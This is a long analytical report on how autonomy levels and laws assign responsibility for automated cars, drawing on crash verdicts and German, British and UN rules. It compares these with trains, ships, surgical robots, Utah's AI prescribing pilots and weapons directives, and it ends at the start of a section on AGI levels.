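Tesla's side cited Level 2 mainly to argue that the driver had to pay attention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it was well known by 2019 that Autopilot users had to watch the road, and cites a 2018 news article explaining the levels. But in the insurers' survey that same year, nearly half of drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot. That does not excuse McGee, but it suggests that many people underestimated how much attention the system needed.

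The level also served as a kind of warning. Florida law does not require a manufacturer to warn of obvious dangers, and if everyone knows that a Level 2 car needs an attentive driver, the danger of looking away is obvious. The plaintiffs could answer that Tesla had undermined the warning by calling the system Autopilot. Every owner saw that name, but someone who read "Level 2" in a news article would need to know what the term meant.

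Much of the plaintiffs' case hardly depended on the car's level of automation. They could accept that McGee had to watch the road and still argue that Tesla should have expected some drivers not to, and designed for it. The jury blamed McGee for most of the harm and Tesla for a third, which is consistent with this argument. The NTSB had reasoned similarly about the Williston crash, criticising both the driver for his inattention and the design for letting it last so long.

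The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this punishes companies for adding safety features. A car without Autopilot would not have needed geofencing, so Tesla might have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance. The objection is reasonable for features that mostly prevent crashes, but it is less persuasive for one that also encourages drivers to stop watching the road, especially as research has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

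### Did the person take the blame?

Of these cases, the Arizona crash comes closest to Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Uber decided that its car would not brake hard in an emergency and removed the second employee from the car, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. The NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have predicted it.

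But Vasquez had more control than the phrase suggests. She had working brakes and an unobstructed view, and she spent a third of the drive looking down. She arguably deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally responsible. Polk did not explain her decision not to charge Uber, so nobody can say whether it was right.

Benavides fits the idea poorly. McGee bears most of the fault, but the jury punished Tesla severely, and the headlines focused on the company. In Williston, the lorry driver received the legal penalty, despite having no part in the automation.

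These few cases can't show what usually happens. They became famous because they involved deaths, new technology and well-known companies. Most civil claims end in settlements, which are often confidential. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury divided the fault between the company, Vasquez and Herzberg. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million settlement, the public might never have learned that a jury would find it one-third responsible. Electrek reported in February 2026 that dozens of similar cases against Tesla were under way. A few more verdicts would help show whether Benavides is unusual.

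In all these cases the person was supposed to be watching the road. There appears to be no well-known verdict about a Level 3 feature, whose user is allowed to look away. Such a case would depend on different facts, such as whether the car requested that the user take over and how many seconds it allowed. Mercedes-Benz said in 2023 that established liability law would determine who was liable for a crash in its Level 3 cars, according to Houck. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, warned owners not to assume that switching the system on would free them from liability.

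## Laws that assign responsibility by role, and the retreat from Level 3, 2017 to 2026

No verdict on a Level 3 crash is well known, so the written law is the best guide to who would be responsible for a missed takeover. Germany and Britain have both passed acts that define roles for the people and companies involved with an automated car and give each role its own duties. UN rules specify what the car must do while it waits for someone to take over. None of them uses the SAE level to determine who is responsible.

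### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017, before the UN or EU had any rules on using cars with automated driving features. Under the statute, which Haufe's *§§ 1* reproduces, anyone who switches on an automated feature and uses it to drive is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The driver may turn away from the traffic, but must resume control without delay when the car requests it, or when they notice, or ought to notice, that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold.

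The act doesn't specify how many seconds "without delay" allows. According to a Bundestag briefing, the phrase means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, had already objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill defined neither a timely takeover request nor the "intended use" that drivers had to keep to.

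Victims don't have to wait for a court to settle such questions. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out who owes what:

- The keeper, usually the owner, is liable for harm the car causes, whether or not anyone was careless. A software fault is no excuse.
- The driver is liable too, unless they can prove that they took proper care.
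- The maker may be liable for a defective product.

The car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. These attempts are slow and often fail, because insurers have limited access to the car's data and struggle to prove a software fault. The car must at least record when the system was on and when it requested a takeover.

(The act's vocabulary is a trap for foreign readers. It refers to "highly or fully automated" driving, and the research service reads both terms as SAE Level 3, so a "fully automated" German car still needs a driver. A government bill of January 2026 proposed "automated driving" as a single replacement. The Bundestag passed an amended version in March, and the upper house consented in May, as Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records.)

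In 2021 Germany added rules for Level 4 cars in approved areas. These cars have no driver in the usual sense, so the law created a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. For example, if a driverless shuttle can't pass a parked van without crossing a solid line, it stops in the safest place it can, puts its hazard lights on, and sends the supervisor some possible manoeuvres with the data needed to judge them. After the supervisor approves one, the shuttle checks it again and must refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

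A supervisor doesn't have to watch the shuttle constantly. Courts presume that a driver is at fault but don't presume this of a supervisor, so a victim who sues the supervisor has to prove carelessness. The keeper remains liable regardless and takes on extra duties, including regular maintenance and a check before each day's driving. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, thought a private owner could hardly meet these duties and that the legislators mainly had commercial fleets in mind. In April 2026 the German vehicle authority told the research service that no vehicle in the country yet had a Level 4 operating permit.

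### The UN's ten seconds

Many countries approve Level 3 motorway features under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on "automated lane keeping systems". The regulation first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has covered speeds up to 130 km/h. It allows these features only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

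While the system is on, the car has to check that someone could take over. It issues a takeover request if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It also checks for signs that the user is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm two of these signs within 30 seconds, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later.

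If the user ignores a request, events go like this:

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keep driving, show the request with a sound or vibration, and cut off any film or game on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Step up the warnings and add one the user can feel, such as a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin an automatic stop with the hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
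| Standstill | Switch the feature off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until someone drives |

The car stops on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes to get there, and otherwise in its own lane. Including the ten seconds, it needs more than half a kilometre to stop from 130 km/h and about 200 metres from 60 km/h.

If the user only takes hold of the wheel, as someone might in a panic, the car must confirm that they are looking at the road or the mirrors before it gives up control. The user can also override the car by steering deliberately or by braking with a hand on the wheel. This is close to the design Inagaki and Sheridan rated best, in which the car keeps control until the person is driving.

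Giving the user ten seconds to take over doesn't work when a lorry is stopped in the lane. At 130 km/h the regulation requires sensors with a range of at least 150 metres, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. So the car itself has to brake for the lorry, up to its full braking power if necessary. In the version of the lorry crash where the request comes six seconds before impact, a compliant car would have to start emergency braking about 2.4 seconds after the request, whether or not the user had responded. If it still hit the lorry, the obvious question would be what had gone wrong with the car.

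Severe failures, such as a loss of the power supply or brakes, are the exception. The car may then start its stop immediately. Because it may no longer be able to meet all the requirements, the regulation only requires it to "aim at" a safe transfer to the driver. In these cases the system still depends on a person who was allowed to look away, which was Koopman's complaint about Level 3.

### Britain: the user-in-charge

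The Law Commissions had rejected the SAE levels as a legal test partly because a regulator couldn't verify a designer's intention. They also disliked that a Level 3 user must respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the car makes no request. They thought a car should not count as self-driving if it relied on its user to do anything except answer a clear request.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely follows their scheme. A car passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or watching the car or the road so they can step in immediately. A Level 2 car fails however well it drives, because somebody has to watch. A Level 3 car might pass or fail, depending on what it needs from its user.

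The act creates three roles. The "authorised self-driving entity" is the company, often the carmaker, that gets the car authorised and is responsible for how it drives. The company must keep the car up to the standard after sale, and the regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

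The "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat, has the immunity from prosecution that the Commissions proposed, but is still responsible for things like children's seat belts. The immunity ends when they take control or the transition period after a takeover request runs out. During that period the car must keep driving safely and be able to handle the situation if nobody responds.

Some cars will have no user-in-charge because they can drive the whole journey. A licensed operator looks after these cars. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists roadworthiness and breakdowns as examples of the operator's responsibilities. The self-driving entity is still responsible for the driving, though one company could hold both roles.

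Britain's act also created two marketing offences to deal with misleading names. One is using reserved terms such as "self-driving" for a car without authorisation. The other covers any commercial message likely to make people think that such a car can drive itself without someone watching. This second offence would still apply if a carmaker invented a new term to avoid the reserved ones.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The act became law on 20 May 2024, and the government plans to have the detailed rules in place by the second half of 2027. In June 2026 it began consulting on ten draft safety principles, which aim for driving at least as good as that of a careful and competent human, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed in September. The principles do not cover the hardest part, the return of control to a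 user-in-charge. UK government's *Automated Vehicles* explains that other rules will address this. UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, an earlier call for evidence, has a chapter on takeover requests.

A 2018 insurance law makes the insurer pay first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law applies only to vehicles on an official list, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, noted in June that the list was still empty.

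### One missed takeover under three sets of rules

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway when it detects that roadworks have removed the lane markings. It issues a takeover request. The user is watching a film on a tablet with headphones on and doesn't react. After ten seconds the car begins to brake, and about six seconds later it has stopped in its lane. Assume that Britain has also set the transition period at ten seconds.

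| Moment | What the car does under the UN rules | Who answers in Germany | Who answers in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | All the driving | The keeper pays regardless of fault. The user is the driver but can show that they took proper care | The self-driving entity answers to the regulator. The user is immune from prosecution |
| First 10 seconds | Keeps driving and steps up its warnings | The keeper, and increasingly the user, who had to resume without delay | Still the self-driving entity |
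| While braking | Slows down with its hazard lights on | The keeper and the user | The user, who has lost immunity although the car is doing the braking |
| Standing in the lane | Stays put | The keeper and the user | The user |

The German and British rules differ most during the ten seconds after a takeover request. If the car hits a road worker seven seconds after the request, a German prosecutor can argue that the user hesitated culpably by continuing to watch a film, while a British prosecutor can't charge the user over the driving. If the car hits the worker after 12 seconds, the user could be prosecuted in both countries.

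The British rule is easier to apply, because responsibility depends only on the time of the request. It also protects users who respond in good faith but slowly, as some did in the takeover experiments. The German rule can take account of circumstances, such as a user who sees the danger after two seconds and does nothing. The choice of rule makes little difference to the injured worker, since the car's insurer would normally pay in both countries. The maker might also be liable for a defect at any of these moments, for instance if the car should have issued the request earlier.

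### Drive Pilot

In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first system approved under the UN regulation. German buyers could add it to the S-Class or the electric EQS for about €6,000. In 2025 its maximum speed in Germany rose from 60 to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane and behind another vehicle. The American version was limited to 40 mph and worked only in California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. BMW followed in 2024 with a similar 60 km/h system in its 7 Series.

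Mercedes's promise to accept liability for crashes was narrower than many reports said. *SAE J3016*, a discussion among analysts at S&P Global (MacRae and Khan, 2023), describes the company as taking responsibility if Drive Pilot failed, but not if the driver had failed in their duty of care. MacRae and Khan asked what that duty meant at Level 3 and who would decide. A maker is generally liable for a defective product anyway, so the promise may have added little. The exception also covers the most difficult case, in which the driver responds too late.

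In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. Its representatives told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and American regulation, which requires separate attention in each state. BMW dropped its own system from the 7 Series early in the year. The German Bundestag's research service cites press reports in which BMW blamed a mismatch between cost and demand, because the feature needed expensive sensors and computers but worked in few situations.

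Neither company is reported to have said that its customers couldn't take over in time, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about handover. They do show a commercial problem with making Level 3 safer by restricting it. Limiting the system to low speeds behind another vehicle gave the user more time to take over and made the driving task simpler, but it also meant that the €6,000 option was useful mainly in traffic jams. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people bought it. The German authorities count registrations of the car models, but not of the systems fitted to them.

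Mercedes turned to what it calls Level 2++. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes two features. MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive from one address to another through a city while the driver supervises with hands on the wheel. Hands-Free Highway Assist works on approved motorways at up to 85 mph. Selected Californian customers were due to try them from December 2026, and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Mercedes also plans to offer the urban system in Germany from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

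The new car thus does far more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, at more than twice the speed of the old American version, but the driver is allowed fewer other activities while it drives. The driver's responsibilities look much like those of Tesla's customers. Because the system is Level 2, Mercedes can also let ordinary Californians try the features early without the state's permits for automated cars.

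Mercedes hasn't given up on Level 3. It told WardsAuto that it was working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and that the main hardware its new cars lacked was backup steering, braking and power. A Level 4 S-Class robotaxi was already being tested in Abu Dhabi.

### Those still pursuing Level 3

China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025, and a second batch was in preparation by October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The first two models were a Changan saloon, approved for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and an Arcfox, approved for certain Beijing motorways at up to 80 km/h. Companies chosen for the trial ran the cars, so the feature was not yet on sale to the public.

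Tests since then have been more ambitious. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, had put several test vehicles on the road. Volkswagen got a Level 3 test permit in the city of Hefei in October and wants the technology ready by 2027. It was preparing for Level 3 in China in the same year that two other German companies withdrew it in Germany.

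China's mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers driving, communication with the user and remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Clearer rules, such as this standard and the draft traffic law, may well help carmakers bring Level 3 systems to market. In the 2023 discussion at S&P Global, Jeremy Carlson said many carmakers had Level 3 systems ready for 130 km/h, but some were holding them back because most countries had not settled liability. The S&P Global team expected Level 2+ to outsell Level 3 by 15 to one at the end of the decade.

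Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, before Drive Pilot went on sale. Most other plans are for future years. General Motors, for example, said in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving in the United States from 2028.

### The UN's global rules of 2026

German studies and companies named the lack of common international rules as the biggest obstacle to Levels 3 and 4, because a carmaker can't recover the cost of such a system in one country. The UN partly addressed this in June 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

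There are two texts because countries check cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a model before sale, as European countries do. Negotiators were still changing its fallback requirements shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other text, a "global technical regulation", also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars. It requires a company to have a safety management system, test virtually as well as on tracks and roads, present a safety case, and monitor its cars after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

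Unlike the lane-keeping regulation, which covers one kind of motorway feature, the new rules can cover a robotaxi in a city, but they leave more to the company's own argument that its system is safe. National governments still have to put the technical regulation into their own law. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed both texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

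### Robotaxis and the people who help them

A robotaxi has no user to take over, but it can often request remote assistance from an employee while it continues to do the driving. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars were getting this help 2% to 4% of the time. Germany regulates remote driving, where the employee steers, under a separate 2025 ordinance.

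When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some first sent requests for a remote employee to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that the requests had piled up and that the delays added to the congestion. The cars remained at Level 4 throughout, but the level doesn't specify how many staff a fleet needs when something goes wrong across a whole city.

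A simpler gap in the law involved traffic tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They had nobody to ticket, so they contacted the company. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company behind a driverless car.

The notice goes to the company and carries no fine, but the company must report it to the DMV, which can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. For a company with thousands of cars, losing a permit is a much bigger threat than a ticket, provided the DMV is willing to act. The state also requires companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. A remote assistant doesn't get the ticket under this scheme, which seems right when the car chose how to turn but could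 be too generous when the assistant carelessly told it to turn.

### A "computer driver"

Philip Koopman and William Widen, the law professor who warned Level 3 owners about liability, want American negligence law to treat the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If it ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would only have to show that a careful person would have stopped, and the manufacturer would pay. Under product liability, the victim may need to hire experts to find a defect in the software and propose a better design, which few people can afford after an ordinary collision.

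They also propose that, for at least ten seconds after a takeover request, the person would not be legally at fault for failing to prevent a crash. This is much like the British immunity, except that it applies to civil claims.

One objection is that negligence suits people better than machines. Suppose a fleet has half as many crashes as human drivers, but odd software mistakes cause some crashes that any careful person would have avoided. The manufacturer would be negligent in each of those cases and would get no credit for the crashes its cars avoided, which might discourage it from selling a car that would save lives. A human standard could also be too lenient for a machine that can see in the dark and never gets tired.

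The second half of the objection is more serious, and courts would probably have to raise the standard as the machines improved. The first half proves less than it seems to, because a person who has driven for thirty years without an accident still has to pay in full when they run a red light.

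## Levels for ships, trains, medicine and weapons

Cars are a hard test for autonomy levels because carmakers sell them to people with little training, who use them on public roads. Railways, shipping companies, hospitals and armed forces also divide work between people and machines, and some of them use numbered scales. If the same confusion appears there, the problem is probably with levels in general rather than with how they have been applied to driving, which may otherwise be the explanation.

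### Trains: grades on a closed track

Trains have "grades of automation". The International Association of Public Transport defined them and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later took them over, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, reproduces an IEC table that lists the jobs involved in running a train and gives each one to staff or to the system. In outline:

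| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, on-sight | Controls the points | Drive by what they can see |
| 1, non-automated | Secures the route, keeps trains apart and partly supervises speed | Drive, watch the track and work the doors |
| 2, semi-automated | Also keeps the speed safe and adjusts it | Watch the track from the cab, work the doors and handle emergencies |
| 3, driverless | Also drives and prevents collisions | May work the doors, and handle emergencies |
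| 4, unattended | Also puts trains into service and takes them out | May handle emergencies from a control centre |

(The sources differ slightly on grade 2. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) quotes a description in which the system adjusts the speed. The British table leaves acceleration and braking with staff, though a note allows a technical system to do the work.)

The railway chooses the grade when it plans a line. In Britain, it must by law carry out a comprehensive risk assessment for grade 2 or above, covering who or what performs each job in the table. The regulator expects any system that replaces a person to be at least as safe as that person. The grade determines what the railway has to assess, but the railway remains responsible for safety at every grade.

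The grade of automation also describes how a railway runs its trains, which anyone can check, while a carmaker's design intent is harder to verify. London's Docklands Light Railway could technically run at grade 4, but it counts as grade 3 because it keeps a member of staff on board.

Handover is much easier on a railway because the train can usually stop and wait. If an unattended train detects something on the track and brakes, it may not move again until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how staff dealt with it, and that it is safe to continue, which does not have to happen within ten seconds. When a train passes from a grade 4 area to a lower-grade one, the change happens at a place the railway has planned for.

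A closed track makes this possible. Barriers along the platform edge can keep people off the line, and the regulator requires trains to detect obstacles only where that is necessary for safety and reasonably practicable. Metros have run at grade 4 for more than 30 years. The same scale has been much less useful for automating trains on open track. On Europe's main lines, which are far less enclosed, only a few projects have reached even grade 2, and Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, thinks grades 3 and 4 still need development.

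Passengers can also misunderstand the grades without harm, because they have no duties that depend on the grade. The driver, who most needs to understand grade 2, has been trained.

*Automation in Railway*, a conference paper on how railway jobs change, found that operators at grade 2 have fewer active tasks and mostly monitor technical systems, which Bainbridge thought people did badly. The grades can also mislead readers about staffing. Community of Metros, a benchmarking group, found that some grade 4 lines have attendants on every train for reasons other than running it, although the grade definitions assume that anyone working on board is needed to run the train.

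### Ships: four degrees, then none

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018. For the review it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

1. Some operations are automated, and seafarers on board are ready to take control.
2. Someone elsewhere controls the ship, with seafarers on board.
3. Someone elsewhere controls the ship, with no seafarers on board.
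4. The ship's own system makes the decisions.

The degrees mix two questions, what controls the ship and where the people are. An employee in an office could steer a degree 3 ship by hand all day, while a degree 1 ship with a full crew could do most of its own navigation. The IMO also accepted that a ship might operate at several degrees during one voyage. The Defense Science Board objected to levels for drones for the same reason.

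In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The text, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), refers to "modes of operation", and its definitions contain no numbered degrees. A mode specifies which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and where they are. The company seeking approval proposes the modes. The ship's flag state, the country that registers it, then approves them and issues a certificate summarizing who does what.

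A cargo ship with nobody on board might leave harbour steered by an operator ashore, then switch to software control in open water. The same human master remains responsible throughout, because the code requires one "regardless of the mode of operation". The master can work from a control centre ashore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. A voyage may have several masters, but only one at a time.

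Under the code, when one master ashore hands over to another, the second should have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. Under the British rule for cars, the user becomes responsible when the transition period ends, even if they are not ready. The code can allow more time because most changes of command are planned.

Its provisions for unplanned changes are more demanding. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. The code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" without specifying a number of seconds, but operators may have neither when a ship is in trouble near rocks. If the ship can't stay within its approved limits, it has to enter a fallback state planned in advance. This isn't necessarily required when a single system leaves its own design conditions, as long as the ship as a whole can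 still operate safely.

The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026)). There is little evidence yet of how well a master ashore can look after one or more ships. The code's only guidance on the number of ships is that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reassessing the approval.

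### Surgical robots: a scale with no legal effect

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for surgical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that this scale comes from the one for cars. At Level 0 the robot has no autonomy, and at Level 1 it assists a surgeon who stays in continuous control. At Level 2 it carries out a task that the surgeon starts. At Level 3 it draws up a plan for the surgeon to approve, and at Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision. At Level 5 it needs no surgeon.

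Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version of this scale to classify the surgical robots on the American market. They found 49 in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases up to December 2023, and put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, still relied on this count.

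The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplants. The da Vinci robot, which surgeons use to operate inside the chest, is at Level 1 because the surgeon controls every movement. A hair transplant is less dangerous than chest surgery, and Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends more on the procedure than on the level of autonomy.

The researchers assigned these levels, not the makers or the FDA, and other researchers would have assigned them differently. *Surgery 4.0*, another 2026 paper, describes robots that mill bone from an approved plan as Level 4, one level higher than in the count. In California, such a disagreement over a car could determine whether its maker needed a permit. For surgical robots it has no legal consequences, because the FDA regulates all of them as moderate-risk devices and holds the surgeon responsible for the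 procedure's safety.

The FDA calls these machines "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the assumption that the surgeon directly controls them throughout. That fits the da Vinci well but poorly describes the bone-milling robot, which cuts while the surgeon watches a screen and the cutting tool. The surgeon now supervises instead of cutting but has the same responsibility as before. Lee and colleagues think this arrangement may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones, and they want regulators to take the level of autonomy into account.

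Even without using levels, regulators may already get more evidence on the more autonomous robots. All three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2 had clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain because only seven robots were above Level 1. The count also found that the makers of three robots promoted machine-learning features that did not appear in the FDA's summaries, a mismatch similar to those in car advertising.

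### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In autumn 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The agreement between the state and the company, Nolla Health, sets out which drugs the system can prescribe, to whom, and how closely doctors must check it, but does not assign it an autonomy level.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, doctors check a sample every week. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

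Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If that rate holds, a doctor would disagree with fewer than four prescriptions in every 100. In the first stage, the doctor could correct these in time, but in the second, the patient might already be using the cream. In the third, nobody would look at most of them. This risk seems reasonable for a mild skin treatment, but it would not be for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

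According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", so reaching the patient numbers does not automatically loosen oversight. A tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the doctors checking it, and it does not advance if it misses that target.

An earlier pilot shows why the choice of target matters. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew doctors' prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the pilot suspended, but the state declined, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" (law firm Hooper Lundy).

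The state has since tightened the conditions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, even if 240 of them were for blood pressure pills and showed very little about how the system handled antidepressants. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to lighter oversight. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

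The rules on responsibility are the same at every stage. Each prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence, the company must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, and patients can sue as usual. This makes it easy to identify someone to hold responsible, but in the third stage the doctor's name will be on many prescriptions that no doctor has read. A doctor blamed for one of those would be in something close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the required insurance should at least keep the doctor from paying alone.

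Utah can relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the system counts as a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

### Weapons: in, on or out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's role. Human Rights Watch gave the standard definitions in *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets itself while someone watches and can stop it. With humans "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without anyone commanding or supervising it.

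These terms describe who can act, but not whether they can act well. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and a British military inquiry found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operators were in the loop, but their information about the target came largely from the system that had misclassified it.

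The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not, however, require a person in the loop. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before a strike, when choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

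The directive divides weapons into classes with different review requirements. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select targets itself. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle.

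Like California's permits for carmakers, this boundary gives weapons programmes an incentive to seek the lower class, which gets less scrutiny. Unlike in California, the reviewers work for the organisation buying the weapon. The directive is also a department policy, not a statute, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case. Whoever authorises or operates a weapon must still follow the law of war, whatever the weapon's class.

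Human control of AI came up when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

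Even in writing, the word "involved" would commit neither side to much, because it could describe either the person who approves each shot or the commander who launched the weapon earlier that day. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

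### When a scale settles who is responsible

Railways have used numbered grades for decades without anything like the arguments over Level 3, so numbering alone can't explain those arguments. Driving is different because the person's duty depends on the level, and at Level 3 it can return within seconds. Under the rules for ships, trains and medicine, a master, a railway company or a doctor stays responsible however much the machine does. They are also professionals who know about the duty before they take it on.

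It helps if someone other than the maker can check a system's class. A flag state approves a ship's modes, and an inspector can see whether there is a driver in a train's cab. But responsibility can be clear without such a check. No official assigns the surgical levels and researchers disagree about them, yet everyone knows that the surgeon is responsible, because that rule never depended on the level. The weapons directive, by contrast, has official classes, formal reviews and identifiable commanders, but still leaves open how much judgment a person has to exercise.

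Driving could also adopt the approach of the other fields, and Britain's law partly does so by assigning duties to defined roles. A robotaxi company can take on these duties much as a railway does, but it is harder to find someone suitable for a privately owned Level 3 car, where the only candidates are its maker and whoever is in the driving seat.

Making one person responsible also doesn't ensure that they can do the job. A grade 2 train driver knows that watching the track is their task but may still find it hard to stay alert, and a doctor can't correct a prescription they were never shown. The problem is smallest for trains, mainly because a stopped train is usually safe and the person in the control centre can take as long as they need.

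## Proposed levels for AGI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Several of the scales that researchers and companies have proposed for AI since 2023 are modeled on the levels of driving automation. Some rank what a system can do, up to AGI and beyond. Others describe how much an AI agent does without a person, which is closer to what the SAE levels describe.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

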